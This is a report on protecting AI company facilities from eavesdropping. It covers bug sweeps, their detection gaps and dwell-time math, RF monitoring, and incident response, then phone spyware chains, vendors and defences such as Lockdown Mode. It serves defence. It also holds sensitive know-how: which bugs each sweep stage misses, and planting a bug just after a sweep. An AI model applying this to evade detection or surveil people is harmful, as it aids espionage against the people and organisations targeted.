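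ICD 705 requires a test of the finished room. In a test with instruments, the testers shut every door and play sound at speech frequencies from a loudspeaker 1.8 metres from the wall. They measure the sound at several points, including doors and air openings.

Where a room's construction doesn't block enough sound, masking noise can help. Installers put loudspeakers or vibrating devices on or near the doors, windows, ducts and shared walls. One person listens outside while a colleague raises the volume until speech is unintelligible, and they then fix the volume at that level. A device that vibrates the wall also interferes with contact microphones, as moderate noise did when Okada and colleagues recorded typing through a wall.

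A masking system puts loudspeakers and wires in a secret room, so it could also hide a bug. The specification bans radio receivers in the noise generator, requires staff to disable any recording function, and makes the whole system subject to technical sweeps. Random noise is better than music because an eavesdropper with a copy of the track can subtract much of the music.

None of these measures keeps radio signals in. ICD 705 requires radio shielding only where a specialist calls for it. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* notes that ICD 705's construction details fall short of the NSA's separate shielding standard, which requires up to 100 decibels of attenuation at some frequencies. Meeting that standard takes a metal enclosure on all six sides, with special doors and filters. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) announces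 stricter shielding rules, but DAVIS is a builder and the document also advertises its services.

### What enters the room

A bug is easiest to plant during construction, when strangers are drilling into the walls. ICD 705 requires a security plan before the company awards the building contract, protection of the drawings, and regular inspections during the work. Optional measures include identity checks and random searches at the gate. Once the room is in use, visitors without clearance need an escort who watches them throughout. At an AI company, these visitors include cleaners, caterers and screen repair technicians.

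Equipment needs as much scrutiny as people, as the altered typewriters in Moscow showed. Tampering is harder when the buyer uses a channel where nobody can predict which unit will end up in the room. An inventory with photographs and serial numbers makes a later swap easier to spot.

Some telephones let sound from the room leak down the line even when they are hung up. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center presumes that any unapproved phone model does this until a specialist investigation shows otherwise. With some exceptions, it bans speakerphones on unclassified lines, and it requires staff to disconnect video-conference cameras when they are not in use. Cables should enter through a single opening where possible, and each should be labelled with its purpose so that an extra one is easy to notice. Staff remove unused wires, or ground those they cannot remove, and cap unused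 optical fibres.

### What a technical sweep finds and misses

NIST, the US standards agency, covers sweeps in control RA-6 of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures. According to the text in Open Security Architecture's *RA-06 Technical Surveillance Countermeasures Survey*, qualified personnel examine the site visually, electronically and physically, inside and outside. They look for weaknesses that would help a spy as well as for devices. A thorough team works through roughly these stages:

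| Stage | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical search | Any device, on or off, including recorders and microphones on cables | Devices sealed in a wall or built into ordinary equipment |
| Radio-spectrum survey | Devices that transmit while the team is listening | Recorders, microphones on cables, infrared transmitters, and radio bugs that are silent at the time |
| Detector for switched-off electronics | Circuits in furniture, walls and ornaments, even with a flat battery | Reflectors without electronics, and bugs inside equipment that has its own circuits |
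| Thermal imaging | Devices near a surface that draw power steadily | Devices that are off, use very little power or sit inside warm equipment |
| Wiring and telephone checks | Added cables, unexplained signals, phones that leak sound when hung up | Battery-powered devices, and phones with altered software that behave normally during the check |

The physical search is the slowest stage, but it is the only one with some chance of finding any type of device. The team looks above ceiling tiles, behind socket covers and under furniture, and compares what it sees with the inventory. X-rays can show what is inside an object, but the person reading them has to know what should be there. An X-ray exposed the first altered typewriter in 1984, but the carved seal had passed an X-ray check before it was hung on the ambassador's wall.

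In a radio survey, the team records every signal in the room, compares the result with a recording made some distance away, and investigates any signal that is much stronger inside. The survey can miss a bug that transmits only briefly. If a bug sends a one-second burst once an hour and the team listens to that frequency for ten minutes, the chance of catching it is about 17%. Listening overnight improves the odds, unless the bug is voice-activated and the room is empty. To trigger a voice-activated bug, the team can play recorded conversation during the survey, much as George Kennan, the US ambassador in Moscow, dictated aloud during a search in 1952. A spy who sees the team arrive can switch the device off remotely, so the visit should be unannounced and the vans unmarked.

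A non-linear junction detector can find electronics that are switched off. It sends out a radio signal at one frequency and detects echoes at two and three times that frequency, which transistors and diodes produce whether or not they have power. Rusty metal joints also produce these echoes, so the operator has to tell them apart and investigate the doubtful ones by hand. The detector is the best electronic method for finding a recorder that never transmits. However, the Great Seal bug contained no transistors or diodes to produce the echoes.

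Thermal cameras can detect a hidden microphone because its circuit gives off heat while running. A surface loses roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the room. A bug that uses 10 milliwatts and spreads its heat over 10 square centimetres therefore warms that area by about one degree, which a camera shows easily. At one milliwatt the difference is a tenth of a degree, which is close to the limit of a good camera and can be hidden by sunlight or a hot pipe.

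The team traces each cable to its end and tests it for signals it shouldn't carry. A pulse sent down the line echoes at joints, so an echo where the plan shows no joint may mean a tap. Conference phones are now small computers, so their software is as much of a concern as their wiring.

Most of these stages will miss a recorder inside a working conference phone. The recorder emits no radio signal, the phone's circuits hide it from the junction detector, and the phone's heat masks the recorder's. Only taking the phone apart, or comparing its X-ray with that of a clean one, has a good chance of finding the recorder. Replacing the phone with one from sealed stock is often cheaper.

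### How long a bug stays

Suppose a team sweeps a room every 90 days and has an 80% chance of finding a bug that is there. A spy plants one at a random time. On average the next sweep is 45 days away. One time in five that sweep misses the bug, which then stays at least another 90 days. The expected number of extra intervals is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, which adds 22.5 days:

45 + 22.5 = 67.5 days

In general, for an interval T and a detection chance p, the average is T × (1/p − 1/2).

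| Interval between sweeps | 50% chance of detection | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 45 days | 22.5 days | 17 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 67.5 days | 50 days |
| 180 days | 270 days | 135 days | 99 days |
| 365 days | 548 days | 274 days | 202 days |

A mediocre monthly sweep does slightly better than an excellent quarterly one, and even a perfect quarterly sweep leaves a bug in place for 45 days on average. If staff use the room ten hours a week, a bug in place for 67.5 days picks up about 96 hours of conversation.

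The formula assumes that the sweeps are independent, so that a bug missed in March has the same 80% chance of discovery in June. In practice, failures tend to repeat, because a team that cannot detect a certain design will miss it every time, as American inspectors did with the typewriters. If the team always finds 80% of bugs and never finds the other 20%, which run for three years before they fail, a bug runs for an average of 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 1,095 = 255 days, nearly four times as long as the formula predicts. Changing the team, the equipment or the method between sweeps makes the sweeps more independent and the formula more accurate.

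Assuming a random planting time is also optimistic. A spy who knows the schedule can plant the bug just after a sweep, which raises the average to 112.5 days. A spy who needs to hear only one board meeting can bring the bug in that morning and remove it that evening, so a quarterly sweep will almost certainly miss it. Before such a meeting, the room needs its own sweep, and then a guard on the door until the meeting ends.

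Few companies know what share of hidden devices their searches find. They can estimate it by hiding harmless dummy devices and counting how many the search team finds, but small tests leave a lot of doubt. Finding eight out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

### Continuous radio monitoring

Permanent sensors that monitor for unknown radio signals partly cover the time between sweeps. They are much more likely than a sweep to catch a device that sends one short burst an hour, or one that is brought in and taken out on the same day.

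The case for these sensors comes largely from companies that sell them. Bastille, one such company, describes in its webinar *AI Data Centers & The New Security Landscape* a rogue mobile hotspot in a server rack that connected in short bursts and sent data straight to the internet, bypassing the victim's firewalls. The story is plausible, but Bastille doesn't name the victim or give a date, and the outside expert on the panel advises Bastille. Bastille also announced that the cloud provider Oracle would use its sensors across Oracle's AI data centres. This is evidence that a large customer finds the sensors worth having, but it doesn't show how many bugs they detect.

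Bastille also argues that shielding a data centre against radio is impractical, because seals wear out and utilities need openings. Bastille sells an alternative to shielding, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument is more persuasive for a whole data centre than for one meeting room, where a company can inspect every seal.

Continuous monitoring can catch bugs that transmit only between radio surveys, but it misses everything else a survey would miss, including recorders, microphones on cables and infrared transmitters. If half of all bugs transmit by radio and the sensors find those within a day, while quarterly sweeps find the rest after 67.5 days, the average time to find a bug is still about 34 days.

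False alarms are the other difficulty. An office where 300 people each carry a phone, a watch and earbuds contains 900 legitimate transmitters. If the sensors wrongly flag one in a thousand of these each working day, staff must investigate about 225 false alarms a year, and they will soon stop doing so carefully. The sensors are therefore far more useful in rooms where personal devices are banned, since almost any signal there is suspicious.

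An AI facility with a limited budget should start with regular sweeps of a few well-controlled rooms. Sensors make the most sense as an addition in those rooms, and in server halls, where a hidden transmitter could leak data rather than speech.

### Standards and company practice

Neither of the main benchmarks sets a fixed interval between sweeps. RA-6 lets the organisation choose the locations, the frequency and the events that trigger a sweep. At SL3, RAND asks for premises that are "meticulously swept for unauthorized devices routinely", along with frequent sweeps for intruders and tests in which hired experts try to break in. A company could sweep once a year and claim to meet either benchmark, so anyone judging a facility should ask for the interval, the list of rooms swept and the latest report.

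RA-6 is also easy to overlook. STIG Viewer's *RA-6 Technical Surveillance Countermeasures Survey* lists it with priority code P0, which NIST used for controls outside all of its standard sets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that, outside classified settings, data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals. It advises starting from NIST's set for high-impact systems and adapting it to AI. That is sensible, but the high-impact set does not include RA-6, so a company that follows the advice has to add sweeps itself.

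Among AI companies, Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, has made the clearest public statement. An October 2024 entry on the page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists regular technical sweeps "using advanced detection equipment and techniques", with further sweeps in response to specific events, threats or incidents. It also lists searches for intruders and attempted break-ins by testers. The entry's wording is close to RAND's for SL3.

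Anthropic described the plan as non-binding and said that many of the measures were already in place, without naming them. When NBC Miami reported on the plan in 2025, the company confirmed that it had set up the risk council and security team that the plan also promised, but the report contains no similar confirmation for the sweeps. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and it is unclear from the page whether the plan for sweeps still stands. Other leading developers appear to have published little or nothing on the subject, which may be due to secrecy as much as neglect.

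### When a search finds a bug

A searcher who finds a hidden microphone should not mention it in the room, because a listener who hears can switch off other devices or warn whoever planted this one. The team finishes its visible work, talks about ordinary things and leaves. The team leader then reports in person, somewhere else, to the one or two people the company has named in advance. The leader should not use email or office chat, because the same spy may be reading them.

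Nobody should unplug, open or move a suspected listening device. Losing power may erase its memory, and handling it can destroy fingerprints and other traces. The team locks the door and gives a dull excuse, such as a faulty air conditioner, to keep people out. They record where the device is, who found it and when, and who has entered the room since. Unified Compliance, which catalogues compliance requirements, lists a discovery report for this situation, separate from the report that follows every sweep.

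The company's next call is to the authorities (the FBI in the United States). Investigators may want to leave the device running to see who retrieves it or where its signal goes. The company can agree and move its sensitive meetings elsewhere, but staff should not feed the listener false information on their own initiative.

Meanwhile the company works out what the spy could have heard. It is safer to assume that the listening began when the object that hid the device entered the room, or when builders last opened the wall, than to count from the last clean sweep, since a sweep with an 80% detection rate misses one bug in five. Calendars and visitor logs then show who met there and what they met about. ICD 705 requires SCIFs to keep visitor logs for two years after the last entry, but the bugged typewriters in Moscow went undetected for much longer than that.

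Staff should immediately replace any password, key or emergency code that someone spoke or typed in the room, using a different room and equipment that was never in the first one. Administrators should also end all open login sessions, in case the spy has stolen a session cookie. Investigators may ask for a delay because a sudden mass reset may alert the spy. If the credentials protect model weights, the company should refuse, since an attacker with a working login may need only hours to copy the weights.

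The company can change schedules and patrol routes within days, but it can't replace a research method that someone explained aloud, so it has to plan as though a competitor now knows it. It also needs to warn the people whose names came up to expect unusually convincing messages. Other rooms with furniture or equipment from the same supplier need to be searched, because the spy may have altered more than one item.

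## How spyware takes over a staff member's phone

Sweeping a meeting room for hidden microphones doesn't protect it from an infected phone that an employee brings in afterwards. Spyware on the phone can record the meeting. It can also copy messages, passwords and login codes, which a hidden microphone can't. In 2026 criminals infected employees' iPhones with tools that spies had used earlier. The evidence of attacks on AI companies is much weaker and consists of one disputed report.

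### From one flaw to the whole phone

A phone runs each app in a "sandbox", which stops the app from reading other apps' data. An attacker who takes over the browser therefore controls only the browser. To get further, the attacker has to run several exploits (pieces of code that each take advantage of one software flaw) in the right order.

The attack may begin when the victim taps a link in a message or visits an ordinary website where attackers have hidden their code. A zero-click attack instead exploits a flaw in how the phone processes an incoming message, so the owner doesn't have to open anything. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirms such an attack through iMessage, Apple's messaging service.

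Someone who holds an unlocked phone for a few minutes may also be able to install a monitoring app, or a management profile of the kind companies use to control staff phones. Hackers used a management system against a few iPhones in India, according to Vice's *Malware Companies Are Finding New Ways to Spy on iPhones*.

The later stages are easiest to see in Coruna, an iPhone attack kit that Google captured in full. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists its 23 exploits, which fall into five groups:

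| Stage | What the attacker has to get past | Exploits in Coruna |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | The browser's control over its own memory | 5 |
| Running code in the browser | A check that stops intruders from redirecting a program | 5 |
| Escape | The sandbox | 2 |
| Control of the system | The limits around the kernel, the core of the operating system | 6 |
| Full control of memory | A protection that holds even when the kernel has fallen | 5 |

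Coruna checks which iPhone model and version of iOS (the iPhone's operating system) a visitor has, then loads the matching chain of exploits. If Apple fixes one flaw in the chain and the attacker has no substitute, the attack stops there.

After the exploits succeed, a small program hides inside a system process and contacts the attacker's server. It then downloads further modules that determine what the spyware steals. Attackers can therefore change what it steals without breaking into the phone again.

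Restarting the phone may stop such spyware, but Helme (2026) warns in *DeadTag* that by then it is probably too late. The spyware needs only a few minutes to copy a password.

### What the attacker gets

DarkSword, a second iPhone kit, steals text messages, call history, location history, notes, calendars and Wi-Fi passwords, according to iVerify (2026), a company that sells phone security software. Encrypted messaging apps offer little protection, because the spyware can read messages once they are decrypted on the phone. A calendar and a location history together would also show a spy who met whom at an AI facility, and when.

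Maruccia's *Dangerous new spyware can take full control of iPhone and Android devices* describes ZeroDayRAT, a spyware service that its developer has advertised on Telegram since February 2026. The victim has to install a fake app, usually from a link in a text message. According to iVerify, the service's buyers can then read one-time login codes in the victim's text messages and use the phone's microphone, camera and screen live.

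An app may not need to take over the phone to record its owner. In November 2026, The Hacker News reported on a flaw, since fixed, that let iPhone apps record sound after the user had denied them microphone access.

An infected phone doesn't need a signal during the meeting, because it can store the recording and send it later. An hour of speech takes about six seconds to send over a 10-megabit connection. If someone carries the phone into a shielded room and back out again, the shielding only delays the theft.

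If the machines that hold the model weights accept connections only from certain company computers, an attacker can't use a researcher's infected phone to connect to them. The danger comes from what is stored on the phone. Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026) points out that an attacker could use stolen passwords or session tokens (which do the same job as session cookies) to get into company services, and that the login would look like normal activity.

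What an attacker can gain from an infected phone depends on whose it is. If it belongs to an administrator with remote access, it could be a first step toward stealing model weights. A researcher's phone may hold no useful login and still expose the company's most valuable research methods, because people discuss them near it.

### Operation Triangulation

The best-documented case at a technology company is Operation Triangulation, which the Russian security firm Kaspersky made public in June 2023. Employees monitoring the company's Wi-Fi network for mobile devices had noticed suspicious traffic from several iPhones. Security software can't inspect the running system on iOS, so they backed up the phones and searched the backups for traces of an attack.

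Each infection was a zero-click attack that began with a malicious attachment to an iMessage. The attackers had four zero-days and used them in this order:

1. A flaw in the handling of fonts let code in the attachment run.
2. A flaw in the kernel gave that code access to the phone's memory.
3. An undocumented feature of Apple's chips let the attackers get around the last protection on that memory.
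4. The code then removed its traces and opened an invisible web page, which checked that this was the right phone. A browser flaw let the attackers in a second time, now to install the spyware itself.

The spyware existed only in the phone's memory, so a restart removed it and the attackers had to infect the phone again. One module recorded through the microphone and paused while the owner was using the screen.

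Kaspersky found several dozen infected staff phones. The oldest traces dated from 2019, so the operation had run for about four years before anyone exposed it. Kaspersky did not name the attackers, but Russia's security service, the FSB, blamed American intelligence and accused Apple of helping. Apple denied ever building a backdoor for any government.

This case should worry AI companies. Kaspersky's staff look for malicious software for a living, and they noticed the attack because the phones were using the company's Wi-Fi. If everyone had used mobile data, the suspicious traffic would have bypassed the company's network. Kaspersky recovered the exploits and the spyware, so there is little doubt about what happened, whereas iVerify has neither in the case that comes closest to AI companies.

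### The NICKNAME dispute

On 5 June 2025, iVerify (2025) announced that it had found six iPhones that had probably been attacked. Their owners had ties to political campaigns, media organisations, governments and AI companies in the United States and the European Union. iVerify named none of them, and its technical report refers to "tech companies" rather than AI companies.

The argument in that report, iVerify's *What’s in a (Nick)name*, runs as follows:

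1. **Rare crashes.** Between April 2024 and January 2025 iVerify collected crash data from nearly 50,000 devices. In a tiny share of the logs, the program that handles iMessage traffic had crashed while it was processing a "nickname update", the message that tells a phone when a contact changes their name or photo.
2. **A real flaw.** One part of the program could change a list while another part was still reading it, which corrupted the phone's memory. An attacker might cause this deliberately by sending many updates in quick succession, with no click by the victim. iVerify found that Apple had fixed the flaw in iOS 18.3.
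3. **Unusual victims.** The crashes appeared only on phones whose owners belonged to organisations that advanced attackers had targeted before.
4. **Possible cleaning up.** On one phone, folders for message attachments changed about 20 seconds after a crash, and investigators later found them empty. Spyware operators have deleted their traces in this way before.
5. **A warning from Apple.** A senior EU official received an Apple threat notification, which Apple sends to people it believes spyware users have singled out, about 30 days after a crash on the official's phone.

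iVerify concluded with "moderate confidence" that someone had tried to exploit the flaw and that at least one attempt had succeeded. It also saw circumstantial signs of China, because all the victims had either been earlier targets of the Chinese Communist Party or done something that would interest or annoy it. That description fits a great many people in politics and technology.

Apple rejects the whole account. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, told Axios that Apple's data pointed to a "conventional software bug that we identified and fixed in iOS 18.3" (*Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S.*). He also said iVerify had not supplied meaningful technical evidence.

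The rarity of the crashes is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems, because flaws that depend on two things happening at the same instant rarely cause crashes, with or without an attacker. iVerify's figures are also inconsistent. The crashes make up less than 0.001% of all logs in the text of the technical report, 0.0016% in its table, and 0.0001% in the announcement.

The identity of the victims is better evidence, but its strength depends on what share of the phones in the sample belonged to high-risk organisations, which iVerify does not report. Four of the six phones showed the NICKNAME crash. If a tenth of the sample belonged to such organisations and crashes struck at random, the chance that all four would fall on those phones is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If half did, the chance is about 6%. iVerify says the overwhelming majority of its users are ordinary people, but it counts employees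 of technology companies and government agencies as ordinary, and it found victims in those groups too. People in politics and the media may also exchange more messages, and so trigger a timing flaw more often.

iVerify itself notes that the owner may have emptied the folders by deleting messages in bulk. Similar changes occurred on the same phone 80 days later, but the published timeline shows no nickname crash just before them. Apple's notification to the official in the EU suggests that somebody was targeting that person. It doesn't show that they used this flaw, so Apple can deny the attack without contradicting its warning.

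iVerify says that several independent experts checked its findings, among them Patrick Wardle, a specialist in Apple security. As iVerify words it, though, they have confidence that phone compromise is real and is happening in the United States. Someone could believe that and still doubt that anyone exploited NICKNAME.

A captured attack message or a copy of the spyware would prove iVerify right. Without either, iVerify could strengthen its case by showing that a stranger's nickname updates can be used to take control of a phone. It had not finished testing this, and in its tests an update went through only if the sender and recipient had been in contact before. Apple could do the most to settle the question against iVerify, by publishing how often the same crash occurred across all iPhones and letting an independent laboratory examine the suspected phones. If thousands of ordinary owners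 had the crash too, iVerify could no longer base its argument on who the victims were.

The flaw was real, but its use in an attack is still unproven, so it would be wrong to cite the case as a confirmed infection at an AI company.

### Who sells spyware, and at what price

Several companies sell phone spyware as a complete service that includes servers, training and support. They say they sell only to governments. The public prices are old and come mostly from lawsuits and leaks.

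| Company and product | A price on record | Customers | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO Group, Pegasus | $7 million as a standard price for European governments, 2018–2020 | Governments, reportedly including Saudi Arabia | On a US trade blacklist since 2021; a US court barred it from targeting WhatsApp in October 2025 |
| Intellexa, Predator | €13.6 million for a first year, with up to 20 phones under surveillance at once | Governments, including Egypt according to researchers | On the US trade blacklist since 2023 and under US sanctions since 2024; the US lifted sanctions on three associates in December 2025 |
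| Paragon, Graphite | $2 million for a US government contract signed in 2024 | US immigration authorities; Italy until 2025 | Not blacklisted; an American investment firm agreed to buy it in 2024 |

NSO's figure comes from testimony in a lawsuit that WhatsApp brought in 2019. According to The Hacker News, the case concerned attacks by NSO's customers on more than 1,400 targets in 51 countries, through a zero-day in WhatsApp's voice calls. The court ruled against NSO in December 2024. Intellexa's figure comes from an offer to Ukraine that the New York Times published in 2022, and works out at €680,000 for each phone under surveillance at one time.

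The legal pressure has not stopped the use of these products. Citizen Lab found strong signs of Pegasus on the Serbian activist's phone from December 2025 and January 2026, after the WhatsApp ruling and more than four years after the blacklisting.

On RAND's scale of attackers, a criminal syndicate or industrial spy (OC3) could not afford a $7 million licence, but a leading intelligence agency's standard operation (OC4) could. A government that already has a licence can add an AI researcher to its targets at little extra cost. The price used to give some protection against attackers with smaller budgets.

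### How state tools reached criminals

That protection had largely gone by 2026, at least for phones with old software. In 2025, Google saw three different attackers use Coruna, a kit for hacking iPhones. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid the same code on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone that loaded them.

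Nobody has explained publicly how the kit changed hands. A TechCrunch report, quoted by a reader in the comments on Schneier's *DarkSword Malware* (2026), traces at least parts of it to Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that sells exploits to the US government and its allies. iVerify also says it has some evidence of a leaked US government tool. Two of Coruna's exploits use the same flaws as Operation Triangulation, but this is weak evidence of a common author because Kaspersky and Apple disclosed those flaws in 2023.

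DarkSword, an iPhone spyware kit, spread faster. Several surveillance companies and suspected state hackers had been using it since at least November 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026). The targets were in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine, according to Jacobs's *New iPhone spyware Darksword spread through hacked websites, putting millions at risk*. Researchers disclosed the kit on 18 March 2026. Within a week someone had posted a newer version on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so any competent criminal could adapt it.

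Both kits work only on old versions of iOS. Coruna works up to iOS 17.2.1, from December 2023, and the criminals' version of DarkSword up to iOS 18.7. The ability to break into phones whose owners have not installed updates has therefore spread, but zero-days for fully updated phones are still scarce and expensive. In March 2026, iVerify estimated that up to 270 million devices were running versions that DarkSword could attack.

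### DeadTag and the Instagram advert

Criminals also used forgotten website code to bring victims to their attack pages. Many sites load small scripts from other companies, for example to count visitors. In *Abandoned Analytics Domain Funnels Store Visitors to DarkSword iPhone Exploits*, Helme (2026) traced one such script to a defunct start-up whose web address had expired. Someone had registered the address again, so every shop that still loaded the script now loaded the new owner's code.

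Two weeks later Scott Helme, of the web security firm Report URI, showed that this address was one of more than 660 in an operation he named DeadTag. It sells visitors to any buyer, and most visitors end up at scams such as fake prize pages. One buyer sent iPhone users to an imitation of the betting site Polymarket. Opening the page was enough for it to attack older phones with Coruna and newer ones with DarkSword.

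Helme estimates that the affected sites receive 135 million visits a month, but the DeadTag script does nothing for almost all visitors, and the researchers did not report how many phones it had helped to infect. Other published counts differ; ETV Bharat's *Hackers Use Spyware Ads To Turn 6,600 Genuine Websites* (2026) gives about 630 addresses. It also includes Helme's warning that the attackers seem to be preparing exploits for flaws that Apple has not fixed.

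The script sends nothing to visitors who look like automated scanners or connect from a data centre, so a company that checks a website from its own servers may conclude that the site is clean. Helme's team had to use home internet connections, and change them regularly, to see the attack.

In a separate case, DarkSword infected the iPhone of an employee at a financial institution when an Instagram advert loaded on the screen. The same person later clicked a link that delivered another version of DarkSword. iVerify attributes the two attacks to different groups, both seeking cryptocurrency. It discovered the infection in August 2026, according to Soha's *Mã độc nhắm tới người dùng iPhone* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. The spyware contacted its server every 15 seconds by default. Such regular contact is easy to spot on a company network, but the attackers can change the interval remotely.

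Android phones face similar attacks:

- LANDFALL, which the research team Unit 42 uncovered in 2025, got into Samsung phones through malicious images sent over WhatsApp, as Hackread reported.
- Gallagher (2026), in *Hackers Pose as IDF to Sneak Spyware Onto Israelis' Phones*, describes a fake Israeli rocket-alert app that secretly collected locations, messages and passwords. The hackers sent it out by text message.

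### What this means for an AI company's staff

Ordinary employees are now more likely to encounter phone spyware by accident than because a spy targeted them. In iVerify's 2026 threat report, criminals seeking logins or cryptocurrency accounted for three-quarters of detections. Every DarkSword or Coruna infection at a company was on the phone of someone at or below managing director level, so a firm that protected only its top executives would have missed them all.

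iVerify puts the infection rate at 1.07 per 1,000 among the consumer iPhones it monitors. If that held for an AI facility with 500 staff iPhones, the chance of at least one infection would be:

1 − (1 − 0.00107)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 41%

The real figure could be well below this. People who install a spyware scanner may have a reason to be worried, a company that enforces updates blocks most of these attacks, and iVerify profits when people worry about spyware. Even at a tenth of the rate, the chance would be about 5%, and the facility might never find out. iVerify knew of no Apple threat notification sent to any phone on which it had confirmed one of the two kits, so the lack of a warning from Apple is weak evidence that a phone is clean.

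A criminal who hacks a phone to steal cryptocurrency may not realise that its user works at an AI company. But stolen logins are easy to resell, and a spy could buy one without attacking the phone.

No AI company appears to have publicly confirmed spyware on a staff member's phone. Kaspersky's staff carried infected phones for years before the company noticed and published its findings. An AI company might not notice such an infection, and if it did, it would have good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

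## Protecting and checking staff phones

Staff are unlikely to notice spyware on their phones, so a company has to do most of the work of protecting them before an attack. The sensible order is to decide whose phones most need protection, separate work from private use, limit what those phones can receive, install updates quickly, check the phones for infection, and have a plan for responding if a check finds one.

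### Whose phones, and for what

Priority for phone protection should depend more on people's access and conversations than on their rank. The list should start with administrators who can reach model weights and the operations and legal staff who hold emergency access. It should also include researchers who discuss unpublished methods and the assistants who attend the same meetings. Everyone else still needs an up-to-date phone, since criminals also infect phones indiscriminately through malicious web pages.

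People on the list should get a company-owned phone with work accounts, a few approved apps and no social media, so that their private phones hold no work logins. They will have to carry and charge a second phone, and some will go back to using a single phone.

A cheaper option is a separate work area on a private phone, which both Android and iOS support. The employer can erase the work data without seeing the owner's personal photos. But spyware that controls the core of the operating system can read both areas, so this arrangement protects the owner's privacy better than the company's secrets.

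Staff need a separate phone for travel, because travelling exposes a phone to border officials, hotel staff and local networks. The company issues a new or freshly erased phone with a temporary account that holds only what the trip requires. The traveller switches it off before each border crossing, because a phone that has just been switched on keeps most of its data encrypted until someone enters the passcode. After the trip, the company closes the account and has the phone examined or erased before anyone uses it again. The traveller has to manage without old messages and most files. A travel phone limits what a spy can copy, but spyware on it can still record conversations.

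### Salt Typhoon and CISA's guidance

Even a phone free of spyware depends on a network that somebody else runs. In October 2024 it emerged that a China-linked group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American phone companies. SecurityWeek names Verizon, AT&T, Lumen and T-Mobile among the targets. MeriTalk puts the total at up to eight providers, and reported in December 2024 that the intruders had still not been fully removed from the networks. They stole customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people. Call records alone could show a spy which engineers at an AI company talk to each other, and which of them got late-night calls during an outage.

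The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded with advice for "highly targeted" people. CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) has senior officials and politicians in mind, but much of it suits AI staff who hold information that the same spies want. Its main recommendations are:

- Use an end-to-end encrypted app, such as Signal, for messages and calls.
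- Log in with a hardware security key or a passkey, and switch off codes sent by text message, because an intruder in the phone network can read them.
- Set a PIN with the phone company, so that an impostor cannot easily move the number to another SIM card.
- Check for updates every week and buy the newest hardware.
- Avoid personal VPNs, which only shift trust from the internet provider to the VPN company. A VPN that an employer requires is a different matter.
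- On an iPhone, turn on Lockdown Mode and stop messages from falling back to ordinary text.
- On Android, choose a model whose maker provides security updates at least monthly and commits to at least five more years of them.
- Remove microphone, camera and location access from apps that do not need it.

CISA issued version 2.0 of its mobile security guidance on 24 November 2025. According to Captain Compliance's *CISA’s Fresh Mobile Security Playbook* (2025), the new version adds the military to its audience and includes more advice on messaging apps, such as regularly removing linked devices that are no longer needed. BGR's *5 CISA Security Rules Every iPhone User Should Know* confirms that it still recommends Lockdown Mode.

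### What encryption protects

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone with a key that only the people in the conversation hold. The phone company cannot read the data it carries, so an intruder in its network, such as Salt Typhoon, may learn when a phone was active but not what its owner wrote.

Spyware gets around encryption by reading messages on the phone itself, so one infected phone in a group chat exposes everyone's messages. If one phone in 400 is infected, the chance that a group of 20 includes at least one infected phone is 1 − (399/400)²⁰, or about 5%.

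Attackers can also read a phone's messages without infecting it. Jacobs, in *New CISA alert*, describes doctored QR codes that link an attacker's device to the victim's account, so that the device receives a copy of each new message. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) reports a newer trick, in which Russian spies pose as the app's support team and ask for the key to the victim's message backup, which lets them read old messages. Creating a new key blocks later downloads but does not protect a backup they already have.

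### Lockdown Mode and Android's Advanced Protection

Anything a phone opens or processes automatically is a possible way in. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting on iPhones, iPads and Macs, turns off many of these features. Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* lists the restrictions, of which these matter most at work:

| Feature | What Lockdown Mode does | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Blocks most attachments except certain images, video and audio | Documents have to arrive another way, and links don't work |
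| Web browsing | Blocks some complex web technologies | Some sites load slowly or break; the user can exempt a trusted one |
| FaceTime | Blocks callers whom the user has not called in the past 30 days | New contacts can't get through |
| Wireless | Turns off 2G and leaves insecure Wi-Fi networks | Less coverage in some places, and no automatic café Wi-Fi |
| Cables | Requires an unlocked phone before it connects to a computer or accessory | One more step |
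| Management profiles | Blocks new ones | The company has to enrol the phone before turning the mode on |

Ordinary calls, plain text messages and emergency calls still work. For a work phone with few apps, these are modest costs.

Lockdown Mode has two large gaps. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Is Lockdown Mode for iOS and iPadOS* notes that it does not restrict third-party apps, and NSO Group got into phones through WhatsApp in 2019. It also does not remove spyware already on the phone. Dark Reading's *Apple 'Lockdown Mode' Attack Subverts Key iPhone Security Feature* reports that Jamf, a security firm, disabled the mode on a compromised phone in 2023 while the screen still showed it as on. Apple had by then made this harder in iOS 17, but it is still best to turn on Lockdown Mode the day the phone is unboxed.

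Google's nearest equivalent, Advanced Protection, arrived with Android 16 in 2025. A single switch blocks apps from unknown sources, keeps Google's malware scanner running, blocks 2G connections and turns off browser features that speed up web pages but have often contained exploitable flaws. It also restarts a phone that has stayed locked for three days. Users can't turn off the main protections individually. Google's Advanced Protection Program, which CISA recommends to Gmail users, is a separate service that protects the account, not the phone.

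### Whether anyone has defeated Lockdown Mode

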